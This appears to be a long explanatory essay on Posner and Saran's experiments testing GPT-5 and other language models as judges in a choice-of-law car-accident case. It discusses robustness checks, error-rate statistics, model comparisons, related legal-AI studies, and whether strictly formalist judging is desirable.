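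- They turned the passage into a fill-in-the-blank exercise. It failed at that too.

The last two checks test whether the model could recite the decision, but it could have learned about the decision without being able to recite it. Many Kansas lawyers know that the cap is gone but couldn't recite the opinion. The first check is more useful because it shows that the model applied the law in the file, regardless of what else it had learned.

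Knowing about the decision would not have given GPT-5 the designated answers. At most, it would have removed a reason to avoid Kansas law, because Parker would lose nothing under that law without the cap. That seems unlikely to have happened, because the model kept answering that the cap exists.

### Would different wording have changed the answers?

An LLM's answer can depend on details of the prompt that a person would ignore. Posner and Saran discuss one version of this problem, taken from the researchers Gui and Toubia, in which changing one detail may also change the LLM's assumptions about things the prompt leaves out. For example, if a researcher asks a model whether a tenant would accept a flat at two different rents, the model might assume that the more expensive flat is also nicer. The researcher would then no longer be measuring the effect of rent alone. In the accident case, a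 model might assume that a drug dealer drives more recklessly than a paramedic.

Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model that it is in an experiment and what the experimenter is varying. Posner and Saran repeated their study with a new system prompt that did both. The prompt said that GPT-5 was a federal judge taking part in research, that the case was hypothetical, and that the court, the accident location and the parties' sympathetic characteristics were "deliberately specified and should be treated as given". GPT-5 again followed the designated law every time.

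Posner and Saran give "instructing the LLM to directly consider sympathy" as an example of this approach, but their prompt only mentions the sympathetic characteristics and doesn't tell GPT-5 to give them any weight. Drawing attention to sympathy did not change GPT-5's decisions, but that doesn't show what it would do if told to favour the more likeable party. In the war crimes study, an instruction to consider sympathy did not make GPT-4o favour the likeable defendant.

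They also write that this check addresses other scholars' concerns about small changes in wording. It does so only partly, because they changed the opening instruction but not the long file. The experiment's design offers some further protection. For example, the final question always named Kansas before Nebraska, but a model that always chose the first state would have scored 50%. Someone would have to rewrite the memoranda to find out whether GPT-5 would change its answer if one side's memorandum were better written.

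### Why 200 runs are not 200 judges

Jonathan Choi, a law professor who has tested LLMs on legal questions, objects that repeated runs of one model lack the variety of a human sample. Posner and Saran agree. They compare their method to collecting several responses from one person, and say they wanted to measure GPT-5's average response, not to simulate 200 judges.

Suppose a doctor looks at the same X-ray 200 times and finds no fracture each time. This shows that the doctor reads this X-ray consistently, but not how often the doctor is right about other patients. If there is a fracture that the doctor can't recognise, all 200 readings are wrong.

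The runs do put a limit on GPT-5's error rate in this case. If the runs are independent and each has a probability *p* of giving the wrong answer, the chance of 200 correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. That chance is about 13% if *p* is 1%, and about 5% if *p* is 1.5%, so we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1.5%. Statisticians often estimate this limit with the rule of three, which puts it at roughly 3/*n* after *n* trials without an error, or 1.5% for 200 runs.

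That limit applies to the average across all eight conditions. Each condition had only 25 runs, so the limit for any one of them is about 12%. If GPT-5 erred 5% of the time in one condition, it would still have more than a one-in-four chance of making no errors in 25 runs.

Neither figure measures how often GPT-5 would be wrong in other choice-of-law cases. Estimating that depends more on the number of different cases than on the number of runs. The eight conditions share the same crash, the same two doctrines and most of their documents. They also pose only four legal questions, because changing which party is more sympathetic doesn't change the legal answer. Even if the conditions were eight separate cases picked at random, eight correct answers would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 31%.

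Running GPT-5 more times would not make its perfect score much more trustworthy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a paper on using LLMs to grade text, reports that sampling a model repeatedly adds little when its errors are correlated. If a model gets a legal doctrine wrong in one run, it will probably get it wrong in the next.

### How did other models do?

Posner and Saran also gave the accident case to seven other models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, while two models did no better than guessing.

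| Model | Developer | Labelled a reasoning model | Law-following rate | Difference between courts | Difference between accident locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Yes | 100% | No | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Yes | 100% | No | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Yes | 92% | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | No | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | Yes | 79% | No | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | Yes | 75% | Yes | Yes |
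| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | No | 50% | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | No | 50% | Yes | No |

Gemini 3 Pro's result makes it less likely that GPT-5's score depended on some peculiarity of how OpenAI trained it, because Gemini was made by a different company. None of the eight models showed a sympathy effect.

Posner and Saran conclude that their findings hold only for reasoning models. The table mostly supports this, although GPT-4o scored higher than two of the models they label as reasoning models. One of those labels is also doubtful. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout together as general-purpose models, yet Posner and Saran label only Maverick as a reasoning model. Moving Maverick to the other group would make little difference to the comparison, since the average for reasoning models would rise from 89% to 93% and the average for the others from 63% to 66%.

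Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored slightly below the human judges' 52%, but the judges' margin of error is much larger than that difference.

### One answer for both courts

GPT-4.1 followed the law in every South Dakota run and in none of the Wyoming runs. Posner and Saran describe it as "more constrained by the standard than it was by the rule", which would be the opposite of what lawyers expect. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that GPT-4.1 chose the law of the parties' common domicile whichever court it was in.

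For example, when the crash happened in Kansas and the friends lived in Nebraska, GPT-4.1 chose Nebraska law in both courts. That is the designated answer in South Dakota but wrong in Wyoming. If GPT-4.1 did this habitually, it was applying one approach everywhere, which happened to match South Dakota's, rather than following either state's doctrine.

GPT-4.1 would have received a perfect score if only the South Dakota versions had been tested. It was also as consistent as GPT-5, giving the same answer in every run of each condition. Half of those answers were wrong, and another thousand runs would probably have produced the same result. GPT-5's score is more convincing because it switched between the two doctrines when the court changed.

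### Where GPT-4o went wrong

GPT-4o made all 21 of its errors when the court was in South Dakota, the accident happened in Nebraska, and both friends lived in Kansas. The designated answer was Kansas law, which capped Parker's compensation, but GPT-4o chose Nebraska law. Its 90% score implies about 200 runs in total, so it was wrong in 21 of roughly 50 runs in this situation.

Posner and Saran compared GPT-5's explanations with those of the 17 judges who made the same choice in the same situation. An explanation could have more than one of these features.

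| Feature of the explanation | GPT-4o (21 errors) | Judges (17 departures) |
|---|---|---|
| Used the wrong date for the parties' domicile | 12 (57%) | 9 (53%) |
| Contained another factual error | 2 (10%) | 1 (6%) |
| Mentioned the cap | 7 (33%) | 0 |
| Mentioned *Peters v. Peters* | 6 (29%) | 0 |

The most common mistake among both the judges and GPT-4o was to count the parties' current homes instead of their homes at the time of the accident. In one explanation, GPT-4o wrote that the current homes were "split between Kansas and South Dakota". GPT-4o had no 50-minute limit, so time pressure is probably not the only reason the judges made this mistake. The file seems to make the mistake easy, since the case is in South Dakota only because Rodgers moved.

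GPT-4o was more open than the judges about the cap, writing in one explanation that Nebraska's lack of a cap fits "the notion of compensating the victim". It also relied more on *Peters*, the Hawaii decision that favoured the law of the state where the accident happened. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may depend too much on precedents that look relevant when it needs to justify a decision.

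They found signs of cap aversion in GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, but not in GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. They tentatively attribute the aversion to training text that reflects a widespread view that damages caps are unfair.

It was hard to tell whether the human judges disliked the cap or preferred the accident state's law. GPT-4o's errors make the two explanations a little easier to separate. It made no errors in South Dakota or Wyoming when the accident happened in Kansas. A simple preference for the accident state's law should have produced errors in those South Dakota cases, and avoiding the cap whenever possible should have produced them in the Wyoming cases. GPT-4o made errors only when the accident state's law had no cap and the doctrine was a flexible standard. This fits Posner and Saran's suggestion that an AI judge may depart from the law only when the law is vague enough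 to hide the departure.

### Unstable answers to harder questions

On other legal questions, language models have been far less consistent than GPT-5 was here, even when researchers repeated exactly the same prompt.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, used 500 federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They had o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, reduce each case to five paragraphs with the names changed, three on the facts and one on each side's best arguments. They then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 each question 20 times, with the temperature at zero. They called a model unstable on a question if its answers did not all favour the same party.

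By that definition, Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme couldn't determine why identical prompts produced different answers. The cause may be tiny rounding differences, which arise when a company's servers perform the same calculations in slightly different orders. Those differences could also explain why 24 of GPT-4o's decisions changed when Posner and Saran repeated the war crimes appeal with the same seeds.

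The closest comparison with GPT-5 is o1, which also reasons step by step and runs only at a temperature of 1.0. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested o1 on 50 of the questions and found it unstable on 14 (28%).

These questions were much more evenly balanced than the accident case. Experienced judges had disagreed about every one of them, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme told o1 to present both sides' arguments with equal strength. The models also had only a summary of about 665 words, without the full text of the precedents. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis. The answers differed because the models weighed the arguments differently from one run to the next.

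GPT-4o's results in the accident case fit this explanation. Its answers were consistent under Wyoming's rule and varied only under South Dakota's standard, which requires weighing different factors. GPT-5 was consistent under both, but South Dakota's standard is still easier to apply than the law in many of these split appeals, because *Chambers* and *Selle* favour one answer.

Each human judge decided the accident case only once, so we can't tell from the experiment how many would have decided it differently a second time.

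### Questions about the meaning of words

Other researchers have changed the wording of the question. Much of their work concerns "ordinary meaning", or how a typical English speaker would understand a word in a law or contract. While considering an insurance dispute in 2024, the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping".

Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, put the same question to Ministral 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral. It answered that the work could be considered landscaping. When they added "If not, what would you call it?", it answered that such work is not typically considered landscaping. They offer the result as a proof of concept and acknowledge that larger models may be less sensitive to wording. They tested only this model, on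 two phrases, with one answer to each prompt.

Choi tested more wordings in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*. According to *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026), Choi used 2,000 machine-written paraphrases of each of five contract questions and found that various models' answers depended considerably on the phrasing. But some paraphrases changed the wording substantially, so a different answer was not always unreasonable.

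Purushothama and colleagues used more cases and controlled the wording more tightly. They took 138 insurance scenarios and asked about each in nine ways, for example by swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes" or by asking whether the customer was *not* covered. They tested 15 models, including GPT-4, the much older GPT-2, and versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo with up to 70 billion parameters. The models gave the same judgment for all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. Three models gave the same answer to every scenario when asked the basic yes-or-no question.

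GPT-4 did better than these totals suggest. It gave the same judgment for all nine wordings on only five of the 138 scenarios, but for at least seven of the nine on 125 of them. Some of the wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether they disagree with the statement that someone is not covered.

The method may also have made the models look less stable than they would be in normal use. Purushothama and colleagues took each model's judgment from the probabilities it assigned to its first token, so the model could not work through the problem before answering. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), a study of more general tests, attributes much of LLMs' apparent sensitivity to wording to how researchers score the answers. However, Purushothama and colleagues compared their method with reading the models' written answers by hand and found their method more robust.

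The insurance scenarios also differ from the accident case, where Parker's file contains the doctrines and the facts needed to apply them. No document in the scenarios establishes how most people would understand "landscaping" or "accessory", so a model has to rely on what it learned about those words in training.

A follow-up by Petersen and colleagues provides the most relevant evidence on wording because it tested GPT-5 itself on similar insurance questions. According to Purushothama and colleagues, the follow-up found that GPT-5 was fairly robust to changes in wording when it used step-by-step reasoning. Its answers still did not match ordinary people's judgments well.

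## Do language models follow the law this strictly in other tests, and why?

Language models have also applied legal rules very strictly in other experiments, as long as they were told to follow the law. The best evidence comes from *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), which also found that models disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. Results are more mixed on vaguer legal questions, and the order of the evidence has affected models' verdicts in criminal cases.

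### Law or justice, but not both

Katz and Zamir studied what happens when a legal rule leads to an unfair result. Suppose a tenancy law lets a landlord keep the deposit if the tenant returns the keys late, and a tenant returns them an hour late because she stopped to help at an accident. The law lets the landlord keep her deposit, but many people would feel that she should get it back.

Researchers ran six experiments with short written cases and collected about 50,000 decisions. They tested GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, as well as laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

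The people balanced the law against fairness, but the models did not. When Katz and Zamir told the models to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in their decisions and written reasons. When told to decide by justice, the models disregarded the legal rules. The tenant would probably lose her deposit under the first instruction and keep it under the second.

Katz and Zamir also tried to change the decisions by requiring reasons or supplying precedents, which affected people but made little difference to the models. Asking the models to consider how sympathetic the parties were, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less formalist, though still far more rigid than people. The same two approaches had failed to make GPT-4o decide like the judges in the war crimes appeal.

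The weak effect of precedents is surprising because GPT-4o did respond to precedent in that appeal. The results may differ because the appeal had no settled rule apart from the precedents. A model that already applies a clear rule nearly every time can't become much stricter when given a case supporting that rule.

The models' decisions also varied much less than people's. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* reports a similar result for sentencing, based on a comparison of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges', as one would expect when a few programs answer repeatedly.

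### Strictness the law does not require

In related experiments on contracts, GPT-4o was strict in a way that following the law cannot fully explain. *AI and the Law*, a research page on Bar-Ilan University's website, summarises the experiments, in which one party to a contract faced genuine hardship. People sometimes waived their rights, and some shared the other side's losses. GPT-4o almost never shared losses, and it treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally correct.

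Suppose a caterer's kitchen floods the week before a wedding, and the couple are legally entitled to their full deposit back. The law does not require them to demand all of it, so they could be generous and accept half. A model that requires a full refund is therefore stricter than the law.

But language models differ widely in how often they recommend breaking a contract. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, by Rizner and Krzus, analysed 158,388 decisions by five AI systems about "efficient breach", which means breaking a contract and paying compensation because that costs less than keeping it. On identical cases, the share of answers recommending breach differed by as much as 96 percentage points between systems.

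Giving the models a professional role affected their advice in different ways. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, an article about the study, telling Claude Opus 4.1 to act as the client's attorney raised its rate of recommending breach by 24.4 points. The same instruction lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate by 21 points and did not change GPT-5's, which was already at its maximum.

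Contract law usually lets a client choose between keeping a promise and breaking it and paying damages. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave identical answers in the accident case, where the file supported one outcome. The contract study suggests that models may not agree in this way when the law leaves the choice open.

### What counts as reasonable

Courts often ask whether someone behaved "reasonably", a standard with no fixed answer. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) tested 26 models, not including GPT-5, on 25 questions of this kind, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. Each model answered every question 20 times. The researchers also surveyed 500 people online, asking roughly half of them for the reasonable amount and the rest for the ideal amount.

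The models' answers were broadly similar to people's. The distributions differed significantly on 23 of the 25 questions, but most of these differences were moderate. Only four questions showed larger differences, where a randomly chosen model answer would be higher than a randomly chosen human one at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time.

Some of the larger differences favoured governments or companies. The table gives the median answers, with half of the answers above each figure and half below.

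| What is the reasonable amount? | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Time an employer can bar a former employee from working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

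Patel and colleagues also found that the models sometimes treated a standard as if it were a rule. Almost all of them answered that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice, while people's answers varied more. Similarly, in the accident case, GPT-5 applied South Dakota's flexible standard as consistently as Wyoming's rule.

However, the models were not always more uniform than people. Patel and colleagues list the typical distance from the median answer for 22 questions. That distance was smaller for the models on 13, smaller for people on five, and equal on four. On immigrant detention, it was 60 days for the models and eight for people.

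Some of the models' answers may come from legal rules they learned in training. California law presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice from a landlord, and US immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order. If the models were recalling these figures, their answer on detention would suggest formalism more than sympathy for the government. The study can't show whether they were, because it had the models give a number without any reasoning.

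### Predicting a human rights court

*Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse, 2026) tested models on 13 recent cases about freedom of assembly, which Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. In such cases, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has to weigh that freedom against aims such as public safety. The researchers asked the models to predict whether the court had found a violation and to write the reasons they expected it to give.

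The models always received a short summary of the facts, prepared by the court's own staff. Engel and colleagues then varied how much legal material came with it, using six versions in all. The table shows the share of correct predictions in four of them:

- the facts alone
- the facts and an outline of the legal tests under Article 11
- the facts and relevant passages that a search program found in the court's guide to its case law
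- the facts and a "roadmap", in which GPT-5 had organised the relevant questions, precedents and evidence without suggesting an outcome

| Model | Facts alone | With outline | With passages | With roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64% | 77% | 100% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 77% | 62% | 62% | 100% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 85% | 92% | 54% | 100% |
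| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 39% | 46% | 85% |
| Average | 73% | 75% | 80% | 96% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which had perfect scores in the accident case, did not stand out here. With the facts alone, GPT-5 predicted 10 or 11 of the 13 outcomes, depending on how much reasoning it did, and Gemini 3 Pro predicted five. More material did not always help. Adding the passages lowered GPT-5's score at high reasoning from 11 to seven.

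These percentages are rough because each case counts for almost eight points. A model that predicted the wrong outcome did not necessarily misapply the law, since the court had seen the full record and the models had only a summary. Engel and colleagues add that the newer models' training data might have included some of the decisions. Only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 had training data that ended before the court decided the cases.

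The outline of the legal tests raised the average by only two points, too little to distinguish from chance, while the roadmap raised it by 23. Knowing the steps of a balancing test evidently helped less than knowing which precedents and questions mattered in the case. In the accident study, GPT-5 already had much of this information from both sides' memoranda.

Posner and Saran are also working on real cases. *Silicon Formalism* lists their forthcoming paper, "Artificial Appellate Courts", about simulating panels of judges with language models, which they had not published by early December 2026. They explain that real cases bring two problems besides the difficulty of knowing the right answer: a model may have read the decision in training, and published decisions are an unusual sample because most disputes end without one.

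### The order of the evidence

A strict formalist should reach the same verdict whichever side's evidence comes first. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, tested this with simplified criminal cases that researchers had earlier given to people. They varied the order of the incriminating and exonerating evidence, so a model might read about a suspect's alibi before or after the fingerprints. In some versions, they asked for a provisional judgment of guilt partway through.

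The order clearly affected GPT-4o's judgments. Having to give a provisional judgment also affected them, but not in the same way as it affected people's. GPT-5.2, a later version of the model in the accident study, showed similar but weaker effects. Bessis and colleagues tried prompts based on current advice for reducing bias, but none reliably solved the problem.

A model can ignore sympathy and still respond to something else that is legally irrelevant, such as the order of the documents. Posner and Saran did not vary that order in the accident case. However, Bessis and colleagues found the effect where there was conflicting evidence to weigh, and the accident case had none.

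### The official story

Posner and Saran's first explanation for formalism is that models learn about judging mostly from what judges and legal scholars write. Judges do not always give their real reasons in their opinions, and textbooks often present what Posner and Saran call the "official story", an idealised picture in which judges follow the law and never make it. Models may therefore learn this picture rather than how judges actually decide cases.

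In his April 2026 lecture, Posner used the phrase "paradox of the official story" for the gap between how judges justify their decisions and how they make them, the University of Chicago Law School reports. A model trained on judicial opinions may reproduce the reasoning judges wrote down without the motives they left out.

Katz and Zamir's results partly support this. The models they tested were still too rigid when asked to predict judges' decisions, as one would expect if the models had learned to overestimate how closely judges follow the law.

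But legal realists have criticized the official story in print for about a century, and those criticisms are presumably in the models' training text too. Models also seem to have absorbed some of the ordinary moral views that the official story leaves out. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o's bias against the damages cap came from its training text. Arbel's *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) concludes that models approximate ordinary people's judgments about negligence, consent and the meaning of contracts well enough to justify careful use in legal practice.

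The official story may therefore explain how a model behaves when asked to act as a judge, but it doesn't explain why the same model sets the rules aside when asked for justice.

### Guardrails

A second possibility is that developers have trained their models to respect the law. Companies add guardrails against uses such as helping with crimes, and Posner and Saran suspect that these guardrails include something like a rule-of-law guardrail. They doubt that a developer could design one that let a model consider nonlegal factors as human judges seem to.

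They inferred this guardrail from the models' behaviour and did not test for it. A direct test would give a model the same case before and after its developer added the safety training. If formalism appeared only after the training, the guardrail would be a good explanation.

Katz and Zamir's findings count against a strong version of this idea. With a firm guardrail against departing from the law, a model told to decide by justice should still have applied the rules, but it did not. Safety training could still make following the law the default, which a clear instruction then overrides. Engel and colleagues also cite research showing that people can easily push models' answers towards a chosen ideology, so any guardrails seem fairly easy to get around.

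Posner and Saran raise a related doubt about the technology, writing that "a kind of statistical rule-following" is built into LLMs. This seems to confuse statistical rules with legal ones. An LLM learns patterns in text, but those patterns need not favour legal rules. If judges regularly wrote that they had spared a defendant out of pity, a model could learn that pattern as easily as any other.

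### The instruction

The third and simplest explanation is that the models apply the law because they are asked to. In the accident study, GPT-5 was asked which state's law applied, not whether the result was fair.

The human judges had the same task, but judges also have years of experience and a sense of what the law is for, and they may feel entitled to use both without being told to. Klerman and Spamann did not have to tell them that $250,000 might be too little for Parker's injuries. A model that treats the prompt as a complete description of the job will leave such considerations out.

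This explanation has the best evidence of the three, because Katz and Zamir changed the instruction and the decisions changed with it. Their result suggests that GPT-5's formalism in the accident case came at least partly from the question it was asked. Someone who asked GPT-5 for the fairest award might have got different answers, though no one has published that experiment.

The instruction to follow the law does not fully explain this strictness, however. In the war crimes appeal, GPT-4o upheld the conviction even when Posner and Saran told it to decide as a legal realist. One difference between that instruction and an instruction to do justice is that a realist judge still has a legal case to decide, while doing justice replaces the law as the basis for the decision. GPT-4o's refusal to share losses in the contract experiments is also hard to attribute to an order to follow the law, since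 the law did not forbid sharing them.

### Could a model be made to judge as people do?

After their attempts with GPT-4o failed, Posner and Saran speculated that it may be impossible to design LLMs that act like human judges. If this means that models can't depart from legal rules, Katz and Zamir's results show that it is wrong, because a change of instruction was enough to make models depart from them.

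In the evidence so far, changing the prompt has not made models balance law and justice as people do. It is much easier to get them to switch from one to the other.

Suppose judges enforce a harsh filing deadline in 90% of cases where doing so would be slightly unfair and in 30% of cases where it would be very unfair. If the two kinds of case are equally common, they enforce the deadline 60% of the time. A court could get the same average from a model by telling it to follow the law in a random 60% of cases and to do justice in the rest. But if the model followed each instruction completely, it would enforce the deadline in 60% of both the slightly unfair and the very unfair cases. Its decisions would not depend on how unfair the result would be, which is what made the judges' decisions sensible.

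Posner and Saran also point out that human judges disagree because they have different experiences, ideologies and moral commitments, and they find it hard to imagine AI reproducing that variety. The low variation that Katz and Zamir found supports them. But the 96-point spread in advice about breaking contracts shows that different companies' models can disagree as sharply as human judges do. This variety is accidental, though, because it depends on which product someone happens to use.

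All of this evidence comes from prompting models, and Katz and Zamir's models date from 2024 and 2025. A developer could instead train a model on how judges voted, including in experiments where researchers varied the law separately from how sympathetic a party was. That would avoid relying on the reasons judges give in their opinions, but it would take far more data than these experiments provide. The war crimes and accident studies together recorded fewer than a hundred decisions by American judges.

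## Is a judge who always follows the letter of the law a better judge?

A judge who always follows the letter of the law is more predictable and less open to favouritism. Whether that makes the judge better overall depends on how often the rules give bad results and who should correct them. The accident study can't settle this because Klerman and Spamann counted every departure from the designated answer as an error, whatever the judge's motive.

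### Why follow a rule that seems wrong?

One reason to think so is that courts should treat like cases alike, and the judges in the accident study often did not. Of the 25 who sat in South Dakota and read about a crash in Kansas, 16 chose Nebraska law and nine chose Kansas law. If two passengers with the same legal claim had been assigned at random to two of these judges, there would have been a 48% chance that their awards differed by $500,000. GPT-5 would have given both passengers the same amount.

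People can disagree about which cases are alike. If damages for pain and suffering are capped at $250,000, a passenger with $260,000 in such damages receives the same $250,000 as one with $2 million. A formalist accepts this because the legislature has decided which differences count.

Strictness also helps people plan. Insurers set premiums based on what a crash is likely to cost, and the two sides in a lawsuit can settle more easily if they expect the same result. If a judge is equally likely to choose either state's law, Parker's claim is worth $500,000 on average, an amount that neither law would give her.

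Another argument for following the letter of the law is that voters can remove the legislators who passed a damages cap, but not a federal judge. Legislators can also weigh compensation against insurance premiums for a whole state, while a judge sees one injured person at a time. Posner and Saran explain that the usual defence of caps is that juries tend to overcompensate people when a harm is hard to value. They doubt that this would impress a judge who has just read about a disfigured victim.

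In their GPT-4o paper, Posner and Saran discuss bail in New York, where the law allowed judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee. Many judges also considered public safety and the seriousness of the crime. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) built a statistical model to predict the risk of flight, and estimated that using it in place of judges could cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. Because the model was also better than the judges at predicting who would flee, this figure doesn't isolate the effect of disobeying the statute. A formalist therefore can't use it alone to show that judges who went beyond the statute jailed many people needlessly.

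Finally, a strict judge gives likeable people no advantage. The war crimes appeal is the best evidence that this matters, since judges upheld the unsympathetic general's conviction far more often than the sympathetic defendant's. In the accident case, Klerman and Spamann found no clear sympathy effect among the judges for strictness to correct.

### From strict judges to robot judges

Zoe McCallum makes a similar argument for AI judges in *I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026), an essay on the media law blog Inforrm. McCallum argues, partly in jest, for a judge that never gets hungry or has a difficult morning, citing a famous study in which judges granted parole far more often straight after lunch. Other researchers have questioned whether hunger was the cause, because the order of the hearings was not random. Models can be inconsistent too. Bessis and colleagues found that GPT-4o's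 judgments of guilt changed with the order of the evidence.

McCallum also answers the common objections that AI hallucinates and that it is biased. The essay replies to the first that juries hallucinate too, and we call the result a verdict. It replies to the second that human judges are hardly representative, since the share of black judges has risen only from 1.4% to 1.6% in ten years and 69% of judges are over 50. McCallum says an AI can instead learn from "every perspective we choose to give it". But somebody has to choose those perspectives, and the essay's jokes about human judges are no evidence that a developer would choose well.

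The law professor Eugene Volokh makes a more systematic case in *Chief Justice Robots*, a 2019 draft. He would evaluate an AI judge by its written opinions, whether or not its internal process resembles human thought, and compare it with the average human judge rather than a perfect one. In his proposed test, a panel of experts reads opinions by a program and by perhaps ten ordinary judges without knowing who wrote which. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as well as the average judge's do.

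Posner and Saran report no blind comparison of this kind, so GPT-5's perfect score doesn't show that it would pass Volokh's test. The test also doesn't reward strictness for its own sake, so an opinion that makes an exception for hardship and convinces the panel beats one that applies the rule but fails to convince them. Someone could therefore accept all of Volokh's argument for AI judges and still want them to be less formalist than GPT-5.

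Accuracy would still strengthen the case for such judges. In *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, Hasday (2025) argues that if people could show that robot judges were more accurate than human ones, the debate would no longer be about trading accuracy for efficiency. Hasday also reports that some commentators think legal decisions are too indeterminate for anyone to show this. The accident study gives both sides some support, because Wyoming's rule provides a fairly firm measure of accuracy but lawyers can dispute what counts as accurate under South Dakota's standard.

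### When rules give bad results

Lawmakers cannot foresee every case. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), New York's highest court refused to let a young man inherit from the grandfather he had poisoned, although the state's law on wills had no exception for murderers. Few people would prefer a judge who gave him the inheritance. A formalist can reply that the court was still applying the law, because it relied on an established principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. This defence is reasonable, but a formalist who makes it no longer requires judges to follow the letter of the statute.

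Departures from the letter of the law can also improve the law, as they did with the doctrine in Parker's case. Judges who found the place-of-accident rule unjust first looked for ways around it, and many courts later dropped it. South Dakota's Supreme Court did so in *Chambers*, where a judge who strictly followed the old rule would have applied Missouri law to Charlotte Chambers's fall from the bus. The answer designated as correct in the South Dakota half of the experiment therefore exists only because judges stopped following an older rule.

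This example supports departures by a state's supreme court more than by a trial judge. A state's supreme court has the authority to change doctrine that judges created. The 61 judges were playing the role of a trial judge, who has to apply that doctrine. Still, trial judges who resist a rule may help persuade a higher court to change it.

### Is the judges' weakness a strength?

Posner and Saran make the realist argument that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because human judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral, social or policy consequences. They regard even the New York judges' partial subversion of the bail statute as a normal part of the legal system, because it avoids absurd or unpopular outcomes and so maintains public confidence. They also value the variety of judges' philosophies, which they compare to a hive mind.

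This line comes from the earlier paper on GPT-4o, though some news reports attribute it to the GPT-5 study. Norton and Rapoport, a federal bankruptcy judge and a law professor, quoted it from the 2025 working paper in their August 2025 article *I'll Be the Judge of That!*, six months before the GPT-5 study appeared.

Posner and Saran are more tentative in the accepted article on GPT-5. They write that apparently error-prone human decisions "may be instrumental to the development and public acceptance of the law". If so, they add, an LLM's formalism could endanger the rule of law instead of vindicating it. They end by asking, without answering, whether LLMs are becoming better or worse than human judges.

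The judges in the two papers' experiments departed from the law for different reasons. In the war crimes appeal, they seem to have favoured the more likeable defendant, which is hard to defend when the question is whether someone aided a crime. In the accident case, nearly half of the departures involved a plain mistake about where the parties had lived. The argument for departing from the law applies best to a judge who understood the law and set it aside for a good reason, and we can't tell from the experiments how many judges did that.

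### What should a judge do about the cap?

The damages cap is a better test of the realist argument, because a thoughtful judge could understand it and still think it unjust. If that judge chooses Nebraska law to avoid the cap, Parker gets an extra $500,000.

A realist could add that the usual reason for a cap, protecting defendants from juries that award too much, hardly justifies cutting Parker's award, because a judge had already valued her losses.

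But the formalist can reasonably reply that caps may also keep insurance affordable, and that purpose applies whoever sets the award. Rodgers would pay part of the award himself, and he has as much right as Parker to a decision under the proper law. A judge who quietly avoids the cap also overrides the Kansas legislature, even though nobody in the case had challenged the cap's validity.

The Kansas Supreme Court removed the cap openly in 2019 by ruling it unconstitutional. Other state supreme courts have struck down caps because the caps left plaintiffs with inadequate compensation or violated equal protection. A formalist can accept such a ruling if its reading of the constitution is sound, since a constitution outranks a statute.

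Striking down a cap and quietly avoiding it may give one plaintiff the same money, but they affect everyone else differently. The Kansas ruling applies to later plaintiffs too, whichever judge they draw. Lawyers can criticise its reasoning, and voters who dislike it can try to amend the constitution. If a judge privately objects to the cap but writes only about where the car was rented, Rodgers's lawyer cannot challenge the real reason, and the next plaintiff may get a third of the money from a different judge.

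A judge may have good reason to depart from the law without saying so. Trial judges often have no power to change a harsh rule, and if they make an exception openly, later litigants can try to stretch it. A quiet exception affects only the people in the case. Juries do something similar when they acquit a defendant charged under a law they consider cruel.

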